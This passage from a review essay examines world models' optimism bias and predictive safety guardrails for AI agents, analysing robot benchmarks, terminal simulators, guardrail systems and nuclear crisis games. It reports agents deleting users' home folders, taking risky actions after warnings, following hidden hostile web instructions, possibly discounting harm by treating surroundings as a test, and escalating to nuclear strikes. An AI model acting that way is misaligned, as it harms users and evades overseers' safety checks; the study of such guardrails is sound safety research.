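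By this measure, optimism ranged from 12.8% for Wan2.1, a general video generator, to 87.2% for two 14-billion-parameter versions of DreamDojo, a robot world model. It exceeded 50% in nine of the twelve configurations, including all six that take motor commands. Eleven of the twelve percentages are multiples of 1/39, which suggests a small sample of about 39 cases per model.

Further training on mostly successful demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo model better at ordinary tasks and worse at predicting failures. The share of ordinary tasks completed in its videos rose from 14% to 92%, while its optimism rose from 51.3% to 76.9%. For the larger model, the share completed rose from 18% to 92% and optimism stayed at 87.2%.

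That last number reveals a problem with the measure, because a model that shows success for only 18% of correct commands is unlikely to show it for 87% of incorrect ones. The judge assessed whether the two videos looked alike, so it probably also counted pairs in which both showed a failure. The score therefore measures insensitivity to the action, which is a serious fault in a world model but doesn't always mean that the model predicts success for failing actions.

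A low optimism score can also be misleading. Yang and colleagues warn that Wan2.1 scores low because it lacks capability. In one of their examples, its video of the ordinary action already showed a failure, so there was no success to repeat. Their human ratings leave it unclear how optimistic Wan2.1 is, because the paper reports a rate of 50% in one table and 3.4% in another.

In one of the benchmark's examples, Wan2.2 received a picture of a milk carton and an instruction saying that the robot tries to lift the carton but fails. The video shows a successful lift with no visual flaws. Since the instruction stated the outcome, the model failed to depict the failure even though it didn't have to predict it. The generators in the accident study usually showed a harm when the prompt named it, but a failed lift may be harder to depict than burning oil.

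MiraBench's main weakness is that Yang and colleagues report no check that the altered commands fail. They argue that correct physics guarantees failure. When another group ran the same six kinds of alteration on a different simulated robot, 1,196 of 1,680 attempts (71%) still succeeded, including 178 of 336 at the highest severity. The severity scales may not match, so these numbers don't give an error rate for MiraBench, but some of the predictions it counts as optimistic may have been correct.

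### Running the altered actions

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the alterations in *World Models Dream of Success*. Their method, CureWM, repairs a released world model using new data, without changing its architecture or training objective.

They start with a successful demonstration and divide it into approach, grasp, carry and place. They then apply one of the six alterations at a chosen moment, at several levels of severity, leaving every earlier action unchanged. A simulator or a real robot executes the altered sequence and records whether the task succeeded. They keep a type of alteration for training only if its overall failure rate never falls as the severity rises. They then train the model further on its original data plus the altered runs they kept, including those that succeeded.

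The main test used Cosmos Policy on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks. Cosmos Policy predicts a robot's actions, future images and a value that estimates how well the task will go. The researchers added 242 failed and 580 successful altered runs to 2,000 official records for training. They trained a baseline model just as long on the official records alone.

They scored the models in several ways:

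- **Optimism** is the share of failing runs with a value above 0.5.
- **False alarms** are successful runs with a value of 0.5 or less.
- **The value gap** is the average value of successful actions minus that of the matching failing ones.
- **AUROC** is the probability that a randomly chosen successful run gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

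Only the set called LIBERO-Goal supplied altered runs for training. The other three sets tested whether the repair carried over to different tasks.

| Task set | Optimism, baseline → CureWM | AUROC, baseline → CureWM | False alarms, baseline → CureWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 79.55% → 30.17% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| Spatial | 64.03% → 47.68% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| Object | 53.85% → 37.41% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
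| LIBERO-10 | 2.51% → 2.51% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On Goal, the baseline predicted success more often for failing runs (about 80%) than for successful ones (69%). After the repair, the model predicted success for 30% of failing runs and 62% of successful ones. It could now distinguish the two, though it wrongly predicted failure for successful runs somewhat more often than before. The value gap rose from 0.003 to 0.282.

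On LIBERO-10, the baseline gave a low value to almost every run, including 99.1% of the successful ones. Its optimism was therefore only 2.51%, even though it separated successes from failures no better than guessing (AUROC 0.483). The repair barely changed the AUROC.

Discounting is a likely reason for the low values. In training, a future success counts for 1% less with each remaining step, so a success 70 steps away is worth 0.99^70, or about 0.49. LIBERO-10 tasks are long, so the correct value for a run that will succeed could easily be below 0.5. Xu and colleagues don't treat the value as a calibrated probability, and a fixed threshold means something different for tasks of different lengths.

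### How far the repair generalised

The 30.17% optimism is the best result from four separately trained models. The other three ranged from 37.6% to 43.0%, still about half the baseline's level. The test also used mostly familiar demonstrations, with only 53 of the 484 failing runs on Goal coming from demonstrations missing from the official data. Optimism fell from 28.3% to 11.3% on those 53 runs, but they came from just three demonstrations.

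The model might have learned only that runs with some kinds of alteration tend to fail. To test this, the researchers compared successful and failing runs with the same type and severity of alteration. The average AUROC within these groups rose from 0.537 to 0.714, so the model had learned something about individual runs.

The gains came mainly from three of the six types. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip, but stayed at about 0.5 for shaking arms. For bent wrists, AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose, from 35.0% to 68.4%. The model had apparently become more likely to predict failure for any bent wrist, including those that did no harm.

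Training without one type of alteration still improved the model on some of the omitted types but not others. When bent wrists were omitted, the model's optimism about bent-wrist failures fell slightly in one group of runs and rose from 57.6% to 69.7% in another. This resembles the weather results, where models learned from strong storms in another ocean but not from storms with different physics.

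### Why counterfactual failures taught more

A simpler way to get failures is to let the robot work and keep the runs that go wrong. Xu and colleagues collected 8,000 episodes this way, and 238 (3%) failed. They trained one model on 140 of these failures and another on 140 counterfactual failures. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same 580 successful altered runs and the same amount of training.

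| Training data | Optimism | Average value, failing actions | Average value, successful actions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official data only | 79.3% | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| With freshly collected failures | 66.9% | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| With counterfactual failures | 46.9% | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

The fresh failures reduced the model's optimism by about 12 percentage points, but they lowered the values of successful actions almost as much as those of failing ones. The counterfactual failures mainly lowered the values of failing actions.

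A short calculation gives one possible reason. Suppose the training data contain two runs from the same situation, one successful and one failed. A model that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. The best it can do is 50%, with a total log-loss of

2 ln 2 ≈ 1.39 nats

A model that uses the action and gives each true outcome a probability of 90% has a loss of only −2 ln 0.9, or about 0.21 nats, across a pair. Training on such pairs therefore rewards the model for using the action. An isolated failure rewards this less, because the model may be able to fit it by recognising the scene. Of the 140 fresh failures, 69 had a successful run from the same starting state, but the actions in the two runs differed from the first step, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. A counterfactual run is instead identical to the original until the alteration.

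The comparison doesn't prove this explanation, because the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing. The test consisted of counterfactual failures made in the same way as those in one model's training data, which gave that model an advantage over the one trained on fresh failures. A fairer comparison would also test both models on new failures from ordinary operation.

Without checks on the outcomes, the researchers got a worse model that would have looked better to a developer who measured only optimism in training. In this version, they labelled all 822 altered runs as failures, although 580 had succeeded. The model's optimism on the failing runs in its training data was 10.3%, compared with 16.9% for the properly trained model. But its average value for successful actions was only 0.147, and its value gap on new runs was 0.103 instead of 0.282.

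### Cups on a real robot

The researchers repeated the test with a Franka robot arm that picks up and places a cup. Here the model was Ctrl-World, which predicts video and has no value output. They compared the end of each predicted video with recorded images of the successful and failed runs, using the score

*s* = distance to the failed image − distance to the successful image

where distance is the difference between compressed versions of the images. A positive score means that the prediction looks more like the success.

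In two evaluations with 15 failing actions each, a baseline trained further on only successful runs produced success-like predictions for 27 of the 30 actions. CureWM reduced this to 10, which would be compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 53% if the cases were independent. CureWM also trained on more data, with 145 different runs compared to the baseline's 31. Adding 24 successful altered runs to the baseline's data did not help, but the baseline still had far less data than CureWM.

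Three people outside the project watched the videos from the first evaluation. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of 15 videos of failing actions from the model before the repair and in none of the 15 from CureWM. The counts based on the image score were 13 and 6, so the score exaggerates optimism, although it also fell after the repair. With only 15 videos, the 95% upper limit on CureWM's rate of false successes is still 18%. The raters also saw a success in all five of CureWM's videos of successful actions, compared with three of five before the repair, so there was no sign that the model had become generally pessimistic.

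Training on altered cube runs helped the model predict failures in picking up a cube, but training on altered cup runs did not. Altered runs therefore seem to help only when they come from a similar task.

### Better predictions without better control

On LIBERO, the robot completed 96.80% of tasks with the baseline and 96.55% with CureWM. The baseline left little room for improvement, and these runs used the model to produce actions, so they hardly test whether its predictions of failure are useful.

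In RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, 5,000 steps of training on altered grasping runs raised the value gap from 0.017 to 0.067, but control became worse. In 30 attempts at each task, the robot opened a drawer 17 times, down from 28, and closed a double door 23 times, down from 30. The AUROC for detecting failures was 0.634 before any repair, 0.674 after training on the grasping runs alone, and 0.839 after altered drawer and door runs were added. With those runs added, the robot opened the drawer 25 times and closed the door 26 times.

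Part of the problem is that one network predicts both what will happen and what the robot should do. The original training objective also applied to failed runs, so the model learned to reproduce the actions that caused the failures. When the researchers stopped it from learning actions from failed runs, success rose from 17 to 20 for the drawer and from 23 to 30 for the door, but the value gap fell by about half. A developer could avoid this conflict by using separate models for acting and predicting, as Li and colleagues suggested for language models.

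A more relevant test for a planner is to generate several candidate actions, have the model score them and run the one with the highest score. Xu and colleagues tried this and found no statistically clear improvement. As the theory section showed, a model that is better on average can still misjudge the candidate that a planner picks. Their results are therefore evidence about the model's predictions, but leave open whether a planner using those predictions would choose better actions.

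### Whether the data can support a choice

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) ask in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* whether the training data give enough evidence to prefer one action over another. When the data don't, they use their method, CURE, to look for a repair.

In this paper, "support" means how well the training data cover the actions a planner is considering, not which outcomes the model can produce. To avoid confusion, the rest of this section calls it coverage. The test compares the planner's choice with each alternative action *b*:

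certificate = predicted gain over *b* − *ε* × *D*

Here *ε* is the model's estimated error in comparing actions, measured on recordings kept out of training. *D* measures how differently the planner and *b* use actions, with rarely recorded actions weighted heavily. If a planner always picks one action in a scene, and that action and the alternative make up shares *p* and *q* of the recorded actions there, then

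*D* = √(1/*p* + 1/*q*)

Suppose the model predicts a gain of 0.1, its error is 0.02, and the alternative makes up half of the recordings. If the planner's action makes up a quarter of them, *D* is about 2.4 and the certificate is 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05, which favours the planner's action. If the action makes up only 0.5% of the recordings, *D* is about 14.2 and the certificate is −0.18. The predicted gain is the same, but the recordings include too few examples of the action to trust it. A decision passes if its certificate exceeds a small negative tolerance against every alternative that the data cover well enough.

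CURE's repair depends on the test results. It first compares an ordinary model with versions trained to give rare actions more weight. If none passes the test, CURE collects new recordings of the poorly covered actions and retrains. Once a model passes, CURE generates extra rollouts only for actions whose scores are too close to tell apart.

Kim and colleagues tested this on ball kicking and a robot arm, both simulated, and on block pushing in simulation and on real video. They measured regret, the loss from not choosing the best action, scaled so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average. In simulated block pushing, the 22% of decisions that passed the test had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When the researchers instead selected the same share of decisions by a standard measure of image quality, the selected decisions had higher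 regret than the others, at 0.49 compared with 0.26.

Average regret over four of the test settings depended strongly on how many recordings showed something other than the default action:

| Method | 0.5% of recordings | 5% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0.693 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Extra rollouts only | 0.646 | 0.240 | 0.115 |
| More weight on rare actions only | 0.626 | 0.253 | 0.173 |
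| New recordings only | 0.436 | 0.257 | 0.126 |
| Cautious ensemble of ten models | 0.428 | 0.236 | 0.127 |
| CURE | 0.385 | 0.178 | 0.107 |

When coverage was thinnest, most of the improvement came from 300 new recordings. More rollouts helped little because they reduce random variation in an estimate but don't correct the model's errors. The ensemble, which had the same new recordings, came fairly close to CURE, so CURE's advantage over ordinary caution is modest.

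The choice of which recordings to add also mattered. In a simulated block-pushing task whose training data covered some actions poorly, adding 300 recordings of those actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. Adding recordings where the model was most uncertain reduced it only to 0.38, the same as adding more recordings of the usual behaviour. As with the ensembles in the theory section, the model's uncertainty was a poor indicator of what its training data lacked.

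Most of the experiments used a model with 28 million parameters, although the test also separated good decisions from bad ones on a video model with 2 billion. On real video, a separate model scored the actions the robot hadn't taken, because nobody could run them. Those results depend partly on that model's predictions.

The test can also miss rare harms because it checks how often the data contain an action, not whether they contain that action's rare outcomes. With the theory section's 5,000 clean records of the clean-up command, the command is well covered and its estimated error is small, so the test can approve it with confidence.

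### From dropped objects to rare harms

The failures in these studies are common and mild. Across the four LIBERO sets, about 37% of the altered runs failed, and a failure meant only that a simulated household task went wrong, for example because the robot dropped an object. The studies show that a world model can predict the same outcome even when a change to the action reverses the real one, and that matched examples can partly correct this. A model with the same fault might predict the same result for a deletion command whether its variable is empty or set. But the studies don't measure the probability that any model gives to a catastrophe.

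The optimism measure couldn't show whether a model captures rare disasters, even if the test included more serious accidents. It counts a prediction as optimistic if the value of a failing run exceeds 0.5. For an action with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, an accurate model should predict success with near certainty, and so would a model that leaves out the disaster entirely. If tested only on the runs that ended in disaster, both models would score 100% optimism. Telling them apart requires comparing very small probabilities, which a threshold of 0.5 ignores.

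The repair can also distort the model's probabilities. Failures made up 242 of the 822 runs that CureWM added to the LIBERO data, because the researchers chose alterations likely to cause them. The model's probabilities would then need recalibration, as with the repeated examples of a wiped disk in the theory section.

Both repairs also require someone to carry out the doubtful action. That is easy with a cup, and an engineer can test a deletion command in a disposable virtual machine. But developers can't drive a car at hidden pedestrians to collect the missing examples. They would have to use a simulator, and the repaired model would inherit the simulator's errors.

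## Software agents: predicting failed commands and delayed harm

### Simulated terminals

Researchers can easily check a terminal simulator's predictions by running the same commands in a disposable virtual machine. Two such simulators, both language models, are public. The Qwen Team's Qwen-AgentWorld has 35 billion parameters. Meta's Code World Model has 32 billion and was trained on records of terminal sessions and running programs. The Qwen Team reports in *Qwen-AgentWorld* that its model can simulate 4,000 environments for training agents.

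Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, tested both models on 700 short scripts written by another language model. They ran each script in a sandbox with limits of 30 seconds and 512 MB of memory. The world models had to predict what the script would print and its exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, where zero means that the program reports no error. Only an exact match counted as correct.

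| What happened in the sandbox | Scripts | Exit code right, Qwen-AgentWorld | Exit code right, Code World Model | Always predicting a clean exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exit | 612 | 97% | 88% | 100% |
| Error | 13 | 31% | 8% | 0% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| All scripts | 700 | 91% | 77% | 87.4% |

The last column shows a baseline that ignores the script and always predicts a clean exit. It is right in 612 of 700 cases (87.4%), ten points better than Code World Model and less than four points worse than Qwen-AgentWorld, even though it never predicts a failure. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model predicts failures. Qwen-AgentWorld's advantage is that it gave the right exit code for about 41 of the 88 scripts that failed.

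The figure for errors is very uncertain, because Qwen-AgentWorld's 4 correct answers out of 13 are compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 58%. The figure for exhausted resources is more precise, with a range of about 38% to 60%. Imgrund and colleagues also chose kinds of script they expected to be difficult, to estimate worst-case accuracy. The models would probably do better on commands that agents usually run.

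Code World Model scored low partly because the researchers gave it instructions written for Qwen-AgentWorld, as it has no official ones for simulating a terminal. Almost half of its wrong exit codes (74 of 159) came from scripts with very long output, where both models often repeated themselves without ever reaching an exit code.

Predicting the printed text was harder. Qwen-AgentWorld matched it exactly for 48% of the scripts and Code World Model for 23%. When the output depended on something outside the machine, such as the state of a network, Qwen-AgentWorld matched 5% and Code World Model 11%, though nobody could do much better without more information.

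Missing information also makes the exit codes harder to interpret, because each model gave a single answer. Suppose a script has a 30% chance of failing, given the information available to the model. The best single answer is a clean exit, so a model with the right probability would be wrong every time the script failed. Testing the probability itself would require repeated rollouts.

The predicted running times are better evidence of optimism bias. Imgrund and colleagues reran the computationally heavy scripts with a one-hour limit and asked the models how long each script would take. Both models underestimated the time in 95% of cases. If their errors were unbiased, overestimates should have been about as common. Code World Model predicted less than one second for 90% of the scripts and Qwen-AgentWorld for 19%, but 21% of the scripts were still running after an hour.

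An attacker could exploit such errors if an agent relied on the predictions to decide which commands were safe.

Predicting exit codes perfectly would not be enough to prevent accidents. An exit code shows whether a program reported an error, but a command can delete the wrong folder without reporting one, as happened when GPT-5.6 deleted users' home folders. A world model has to predict which files a command will delete, and whether anyone needs them has to be judged separately.

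### Risks several steps ahead

Some damage only becomes apparent much later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the operating system's version of Python to get a project running. The project then works, but the change breaks the package manager and other important services that depended on the old version, and repairing them may require reinstalling the system. A safeguard that looks only at the current step would probably approve the change. A predictive guardrail uses a world model to predict the consequences of a proposed action, and warns the agent or blocks the action.

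In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as predictors for such guardrails. Each model received the history of a recorded task, the agent's proposed next action and some safety rules. It then predicted whether a particular step would be risky, meaning it would break one of the task's rules, for example by publishing personal data. Step 1 was the proposed action itself, and predictions went as far as step 6 in digital workflows and step 3 in simulated household tasks.

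Models with high accuracy often had low risk recall. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are risky. A model that flags 10 of them and raises no false alarms is 96% accurate, but its risk recall is only 20% because it misses the other 40. A model that flags 40 of the 50 and raises 100 false alarms is 89% accurate, with a risk recall of 80%. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the first model.

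For several models, risk recall fell sharply after step 1 while accuracy stayed about the same. But some models recovered at later steps in the household tasks, and Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it predicted the later step directly. The overall pattern fits the theory section's point that a rollout can lose an early sign of harm.

Part of the decline is unavoidable, though. To predict a risk at step 6, a model has to guess what the agent will do at steps 2 to 6, and the recording shows only one way the task could have continued. If the agent publishes the data in only a minority of possible continuations, the best yes-or-no answer is no, as with the exit codes. The test therefore shows that the models miss distant risks, but not that they underestimate the probability of those risks.

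Zhao and colleagues also compared direct prediction, in which the model judges a later step directly, with step-by-step prediction, in which it first predicts each step in between and uses those predictions to judge the later one. Neither method was consistently better. When Qwen3.5-27B had the complete rules and looked ahead to step 6, step-by-step prediction was more accurate, but direct prediction had higher risk recall and more often identified a rule that the agent went on to break.

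Some of the missed risks had little to do with how well the models predicted outcomes. A model may correctly predict that a report will be published but miss the risk because it lacks the information that the report is confidential. Giving the models the complete rules for a task, instead of general guidance or rules extracted from other tasks, could raise recall.

### From prediction to action

A guardrail also has to change what the agent does. Zhao and colleagues compared agents without predictions, agents that could ask a world model for advice, and agents with a guardrail that checked their actions and could block them. In each case below, the same language model served as both agent and world model. The digital scores run from 0 to 100.

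| Agent | Digital safety: none / advice / blocking | Digital task completion: none / blocking | Household tasks confirmed complete and safe: none / blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 73.4 / 85.1 | 83.6 / 82.4 | 23.0% / 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 70.1 / 72.2 | 88.1 / 88.2 | 20.4% / 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 62.5 / 74.5 | 85.7 / 77.3 | 28.3% / 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 75.1 / 78.3 | 89.8 / 85.2 | 27.5% / 26.0% |

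Blocking raised every agent's digital safety score, by 2.7 to 10.1 points. The other results fit the paper's sceptical title better. Advice raised the digital safety score for two agents and lowered it for two. In the household tasks, blocking helped Gemini considerably but reduced the number of tasks the other three agents completed safely. Some of these differences are tiny, such as Qwen3.5-27B's drop of about one task in 161.

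Blocking also took many more tokens. On digital tasks, the agents used about 850,000 tokens per task with blocking and 135,000 without predictions, a ratio of 6.3. On household tasks, the ratio was 3.2.

The world model's advice had little effect, partly because the agents often didn't ask for it. They consulted the model in 25% to 47% of digital tasks and in at most 16% of household tasks. On digital tasks, they changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of changing an unsafe action to a safe one never exceeded 20%.

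To test whether the content of the predictions mattered, Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback in the blocking set-up. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 and lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. They conclude that a guarded agent can become safer without using the prediction's content.

That conclusion is too broad. The irrelevant text replaced the explanation but not the judgement of whether the action was risky, so the guardrail could still block the right actions. An agent that doesn't know why its action was blocked will have more trouble finding an alternative, which would explain the lower task completion. With Gemini, removing, replacing or damaging the explanation lowered both scores, so at least one agent benefited from reading it.

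In another version, the researchers reversed the risk judgement, which should make a guardrail harmful. Safety scores rose to 90.1 for Qwen3.5-27B, 87.4 for GLM and 100 for Gemini, while task completion fell to 13.7, 19.8 and 4.7. A guardrail that rejects nearly every action gives the agent few chances to break a rule. Safety scores therefore also need a trivial baseline, such as an agent that does nothing.

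The researchers also replaced the predictions with actual results by running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment. Qwen3.5-27B's safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions, and GLM's hardly changed either. Only Gemini's rose substantially, from 72.2 to 82.4. The remaining violations don't prove that the agents ignored the results, because running one action can't reveal harm that appears only after several more.

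In one recorded case, a correct prediction did not prevent a risky action. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The guardrail blocked the action and advised switching off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator did not allow it. The agent then proposed the same action again. This time the world model's output identified the strip as still live but gave the action a risk score of 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The guardrail let the agent pour, and the run failed its safety check.

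The threshold matters even more for rare harms. Even with a calibrated score, a threshold of 0.7 would allow a command with a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping a disk. The 0.5 cut-off in the robot tests also ignored such small probabilities. A sensible threshold has to be lower when the possible loss is larger.

### Three systems with reported gains

Three predictive guardrails achieve much better results, according to their developers. The guardrails differ mainly in how they represent risk that builds up over time.

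SafePred asks a language model to describe in words how an action will change the screen and how it will affect the task as a whole. The model makes both predictions from the current step without simulating the steps in between, because Chen and colleagues consider long rollouts unreliable when the environment can change or an attacker can interfere. The model then checks both descriptions against a list of safety rules, and a fixed formula turns the predicted violations into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its action and its plan.

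With GPT-4o as the agent, SafePred raised the share of desktop tasks that complied with the rules from 87% to 99%. On web tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the pages, it raised compliance from 54.8% to 97.6%. The agent also completed more tasks, up from 22% to 35% on the desktop and from 63.1% to 97.6% on the web. HarmonyGuard, which evaluates only the current step, reached 93% compliance on the desktop and 92.9% on the web.

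There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues classified some of the desktop tasks as long-term risks, such as those where an agent might store a password as plain text. Compliance on these tasks rose from 93.2% to 100%. These percentages are consistent with an increase from 41 to 44 out of 44 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. With a general safety prompt, compliance was also 100%, but the agent completed almost none of the tasks.

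SafePred's reported 35% completion rate on the 44 long-term tasks can't be right, because it would mean 15.4 completed tasks. The same rate is reported for all 100 desktop tasks. Of the 35 tasks completed overall, 24 were short-term, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25%, compared with 10 of 44 without a guardrail. SafePred may well help with delayed harm, but these results provide little evidence that it does.

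DreamGuard doesn't generate text. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, trained a small recurrent network, which condenses everything the agent has done so far into a state of fixed size and updates it at each step. From the predicted next state, it calculates one score for an immediate hazard and another for accumulating risk. The training target for accumulating risk is

exp(−(*d* − 1)/*ρ*)

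where *d* is the number of steps until the first hazardous action and *ρ* sets how fast the target falls with distance. Steps more than a set distance ahead of the hazard have a target of zero. If *ρ* is 2, the target is 1 for the step just before the hazard and 0.37 two steps earlier. This deals directly with the problem that an early step looks harmless by itself, such as moving an internal file into a folder that the agent later shares publicly. But the target measures how close a known hazard was, not how likely one is, so the score isn't a calibrated probability.

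DreamGuard averages the accumulating-risk score in two ways, over recent steps and with gradually fading weights, and combines the averages with the immediate score. Leaving out the weights it gives each score, the rule is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)

Three scores of 0.3, each too low to cause an alarm alone, combine to about 0.66. The system blocks an action if the immediate score exceeds one threshold and puts it on hold if the combined score exceeds another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds using safe runs, so that only a chosen share of those runs would cause an alarm.

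On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk accumulates over many steps, DreamGuard caught 96.3% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 3.7% of safe ones. Every catch came before the first hazardous action, by 3.6 steps on average. These rates fit 26 of 27 unsafe runs and 1 of 27 safe ones, so the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. DreamGuard had also trained on other runs from the same benchmark.

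With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, the system caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs, with false alarm rates from 9.8% to 29.4%. On one of them, ASSE-Security, it intervened before the first hazardous action in only 34.8% of unsafe runs. The three benchmarks mostly contain immediate hazards, which leave less time for a warning. Removing the accumulating-risk score, which tracks risk over time, reduced early interventions on ASSE-Security to 25.8% and raised false alarms from 9.8% to 24.9%.

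A check took about 25 milliseconds on average, compared with several seconds for guardrails that query a large language model. Predictive guardrails therefore don't all need the large number of tokens that Zhao and colleagues measured for one design.

In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model called Vanguard to write a short summary of what is likely to happen next, then use it to judge the safety of the agent's behaviour so far. During training, half of a summary's reward depended on how closely it resembled what happened next, and half on whether it led to correct safety judgements. Unlike the log-loss, this reward favours the details that matter for safety.

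On average over four benchmarks, 39.7% of test cases ended in a successful attack or other unsafe outcome without a guardrail, 23% with six other defences and 7.1% with Vanguard. The rate fell most on LPS-Bench, which tests long plans on a computer, from 84.2% without a guardrail to 7.5% with Vanguard. With Vanguard, the agent completed 68% of harmless tasks on AgentDojo, the same as without a guardrail.

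The researchers then varied what Vanguard knew about the future on three of the benchmarks:

| Version | Average rate of unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| Trained without predicting the future | 14.9% |
| Trained normally, but no summary when judging | 12.3% |
| Full system, with its own summary | 7.2% |
| With a summary of what really happened next | 5.2% |

The predicted summary clearly helps. Replacing it with a true summary lowers the failure rate by only another two percentage points, so most of the remaining failures in this test come from the judgement or from how the guardrail intervenes, not from poor prediction.

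That result applies when Vanguard has access to the agent's whole run. With only the first quarter of each run, the average rate of unsafe outcomes was 28%. It fell to 17.5% with half of the run, 12.1% with three quarters and 7.2% with all of it. On LPS-Bench, the rate was 49.8% with only the first quarter. Much of the protection therefore comes from information that appears fairly close to the harm.

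### Whether the two bodies of evidence conflict

The papers disagree less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Zhao and colleagues used general-purpose language models with a method based on SafePred's. They did not test DreamGuard or Vanguard, which are trained specifically to predict risk. On digital tasks, Zhao and colleagues' blocking guardrail improved safety for every agent, as the developers' own systems did. SafePred's gain was largest on hidden instructions, where the unprotected agent had much more room to improve.

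Distant risks were also harder to predict across the studies. Zhao's team found lower recall at later steps, and Vanguard's protection weakened when it had to predict from the start of a run.

A prediction could help the guardrail even if the agent makes poor use of the explanation, and both experiments are compatible with this. Vanguard uses its summary to decide whether an action is dangerous, and it did worse without the summary. Zhao's team replaced the text after the world model had made its decision, and irrelevant text made one of their agents safer. The two results therefore don't necessarily conflict on whether the content of a prediction matters.

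Results for SafePred conflict. When Lin and colleagues tested it on SafetyDrift, it flagged 37% of the unsafe runs and 44.4% of the safe ones, no better than guessing. The test may have put SafePred at a disadvantage, because it was designed for desktop and web tasks and depends on having suitable rules. DreamGuard's developers also had an interest in SafePred doing poorly. Even so, the result is a good reason not to assume SafePred's 99% compliance would carry over to other tasks.

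All these tests use harms that are far too common to be tail outcomes. In the four benchmarks used for Vanguard, between 16.6% and 84.2% of cases ended badly without a guardrail, and about 55% of its training examples were labelled unsafe or potentially unsafe. When harm is rare, a guardrail's false alarms can far outnumber its correct ones. If DreamGuard's true and false alarm rates on SafetyDrift applied to the clean-up command, with its 1 in 10,000 chance of harm, there would be about 384 false alarms for every correct one.

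False alarms are tolerable if responding to them costs little. Suppose that every alarm triggers a backup that costs 50 and that a missed harm costs 1,000,000. With a false-alarm rate of 3.7% and a risk recall of 96.3%, backups cost an average of about 1.9 per command and missed harms 3.7. The total of about 5.6 is far below the 50 per command that constant backups would cost. With the rates that DreamGuard's developers measured for SafePred, the total would be about 85, so always making a backup would cost less.

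The calculation holds only if recall is as high for rare harms as for common ones. With a false-alarm rate of 3.7%, the guardrail is cheaper than always making a backup only if it catches more than about 52% of harms. The benchmarks can't show whether it would, because a guardrail that has learned to recognise common accidents may still miss an unusual one.

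## Behaviour in simulated crises and real incidents

### Four explanations of a harmful action

The guardrail tests recorded what a model predicted before an agent acted. Crisis games and real incidents mostly record what a system did, and we have to infer what it had predicted. At least four explanations can fit a harmful action:

- The system did not predict the harm.
- It predicted the harm but gave it too low a probability.
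- It predicted the harm correctly but gave it little weight.
- It thought the harm would be unreal, because it took its surroundings for a test.

For a system that weighs expected losses, each explanation changes one factor in the same product:

expected loss = chance that the surroundings are real × chance of harm if they are × size of the loss

The table applies this to the clean-up command from earlier sections, where a backup costs 50.

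| Explanation | Chance that surroundings are real | Chance of harm | Loss counted | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (correct estimate) | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Harm not predicted | 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Predicted as too unlikely | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Given little weight | 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Thought unreal | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

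All four faulty systems skip the backup and run the command, so someone who sees only the command can't tell them apart. But they need different repairs, because more accident data won't help a system that already predicts accidents and acts regardless, or one that predicts them correctly but treats its situation as a simulation.

### Language models in nuclear crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated eight invented nations for 14 turns, with the same language model deciding for all eight. The study tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 Chat and a version of GPT-4 without preference training. Each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. Most of the models escalated even when the game began without a conflict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

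The design does not rule out any of the four explanations. The models wrote down private reasoning before they acted, but the instructions did not ask them for a forecast. GPT-3.5 acted as the world model and described the consequences afterwards. It ran on a setting that favours the most likely next word, which made it unlikely to describe rare outcomes. The prompts stated that actions would have real-world consequences and didn't mention a simulation, but the models may still not have treated the situation as real.

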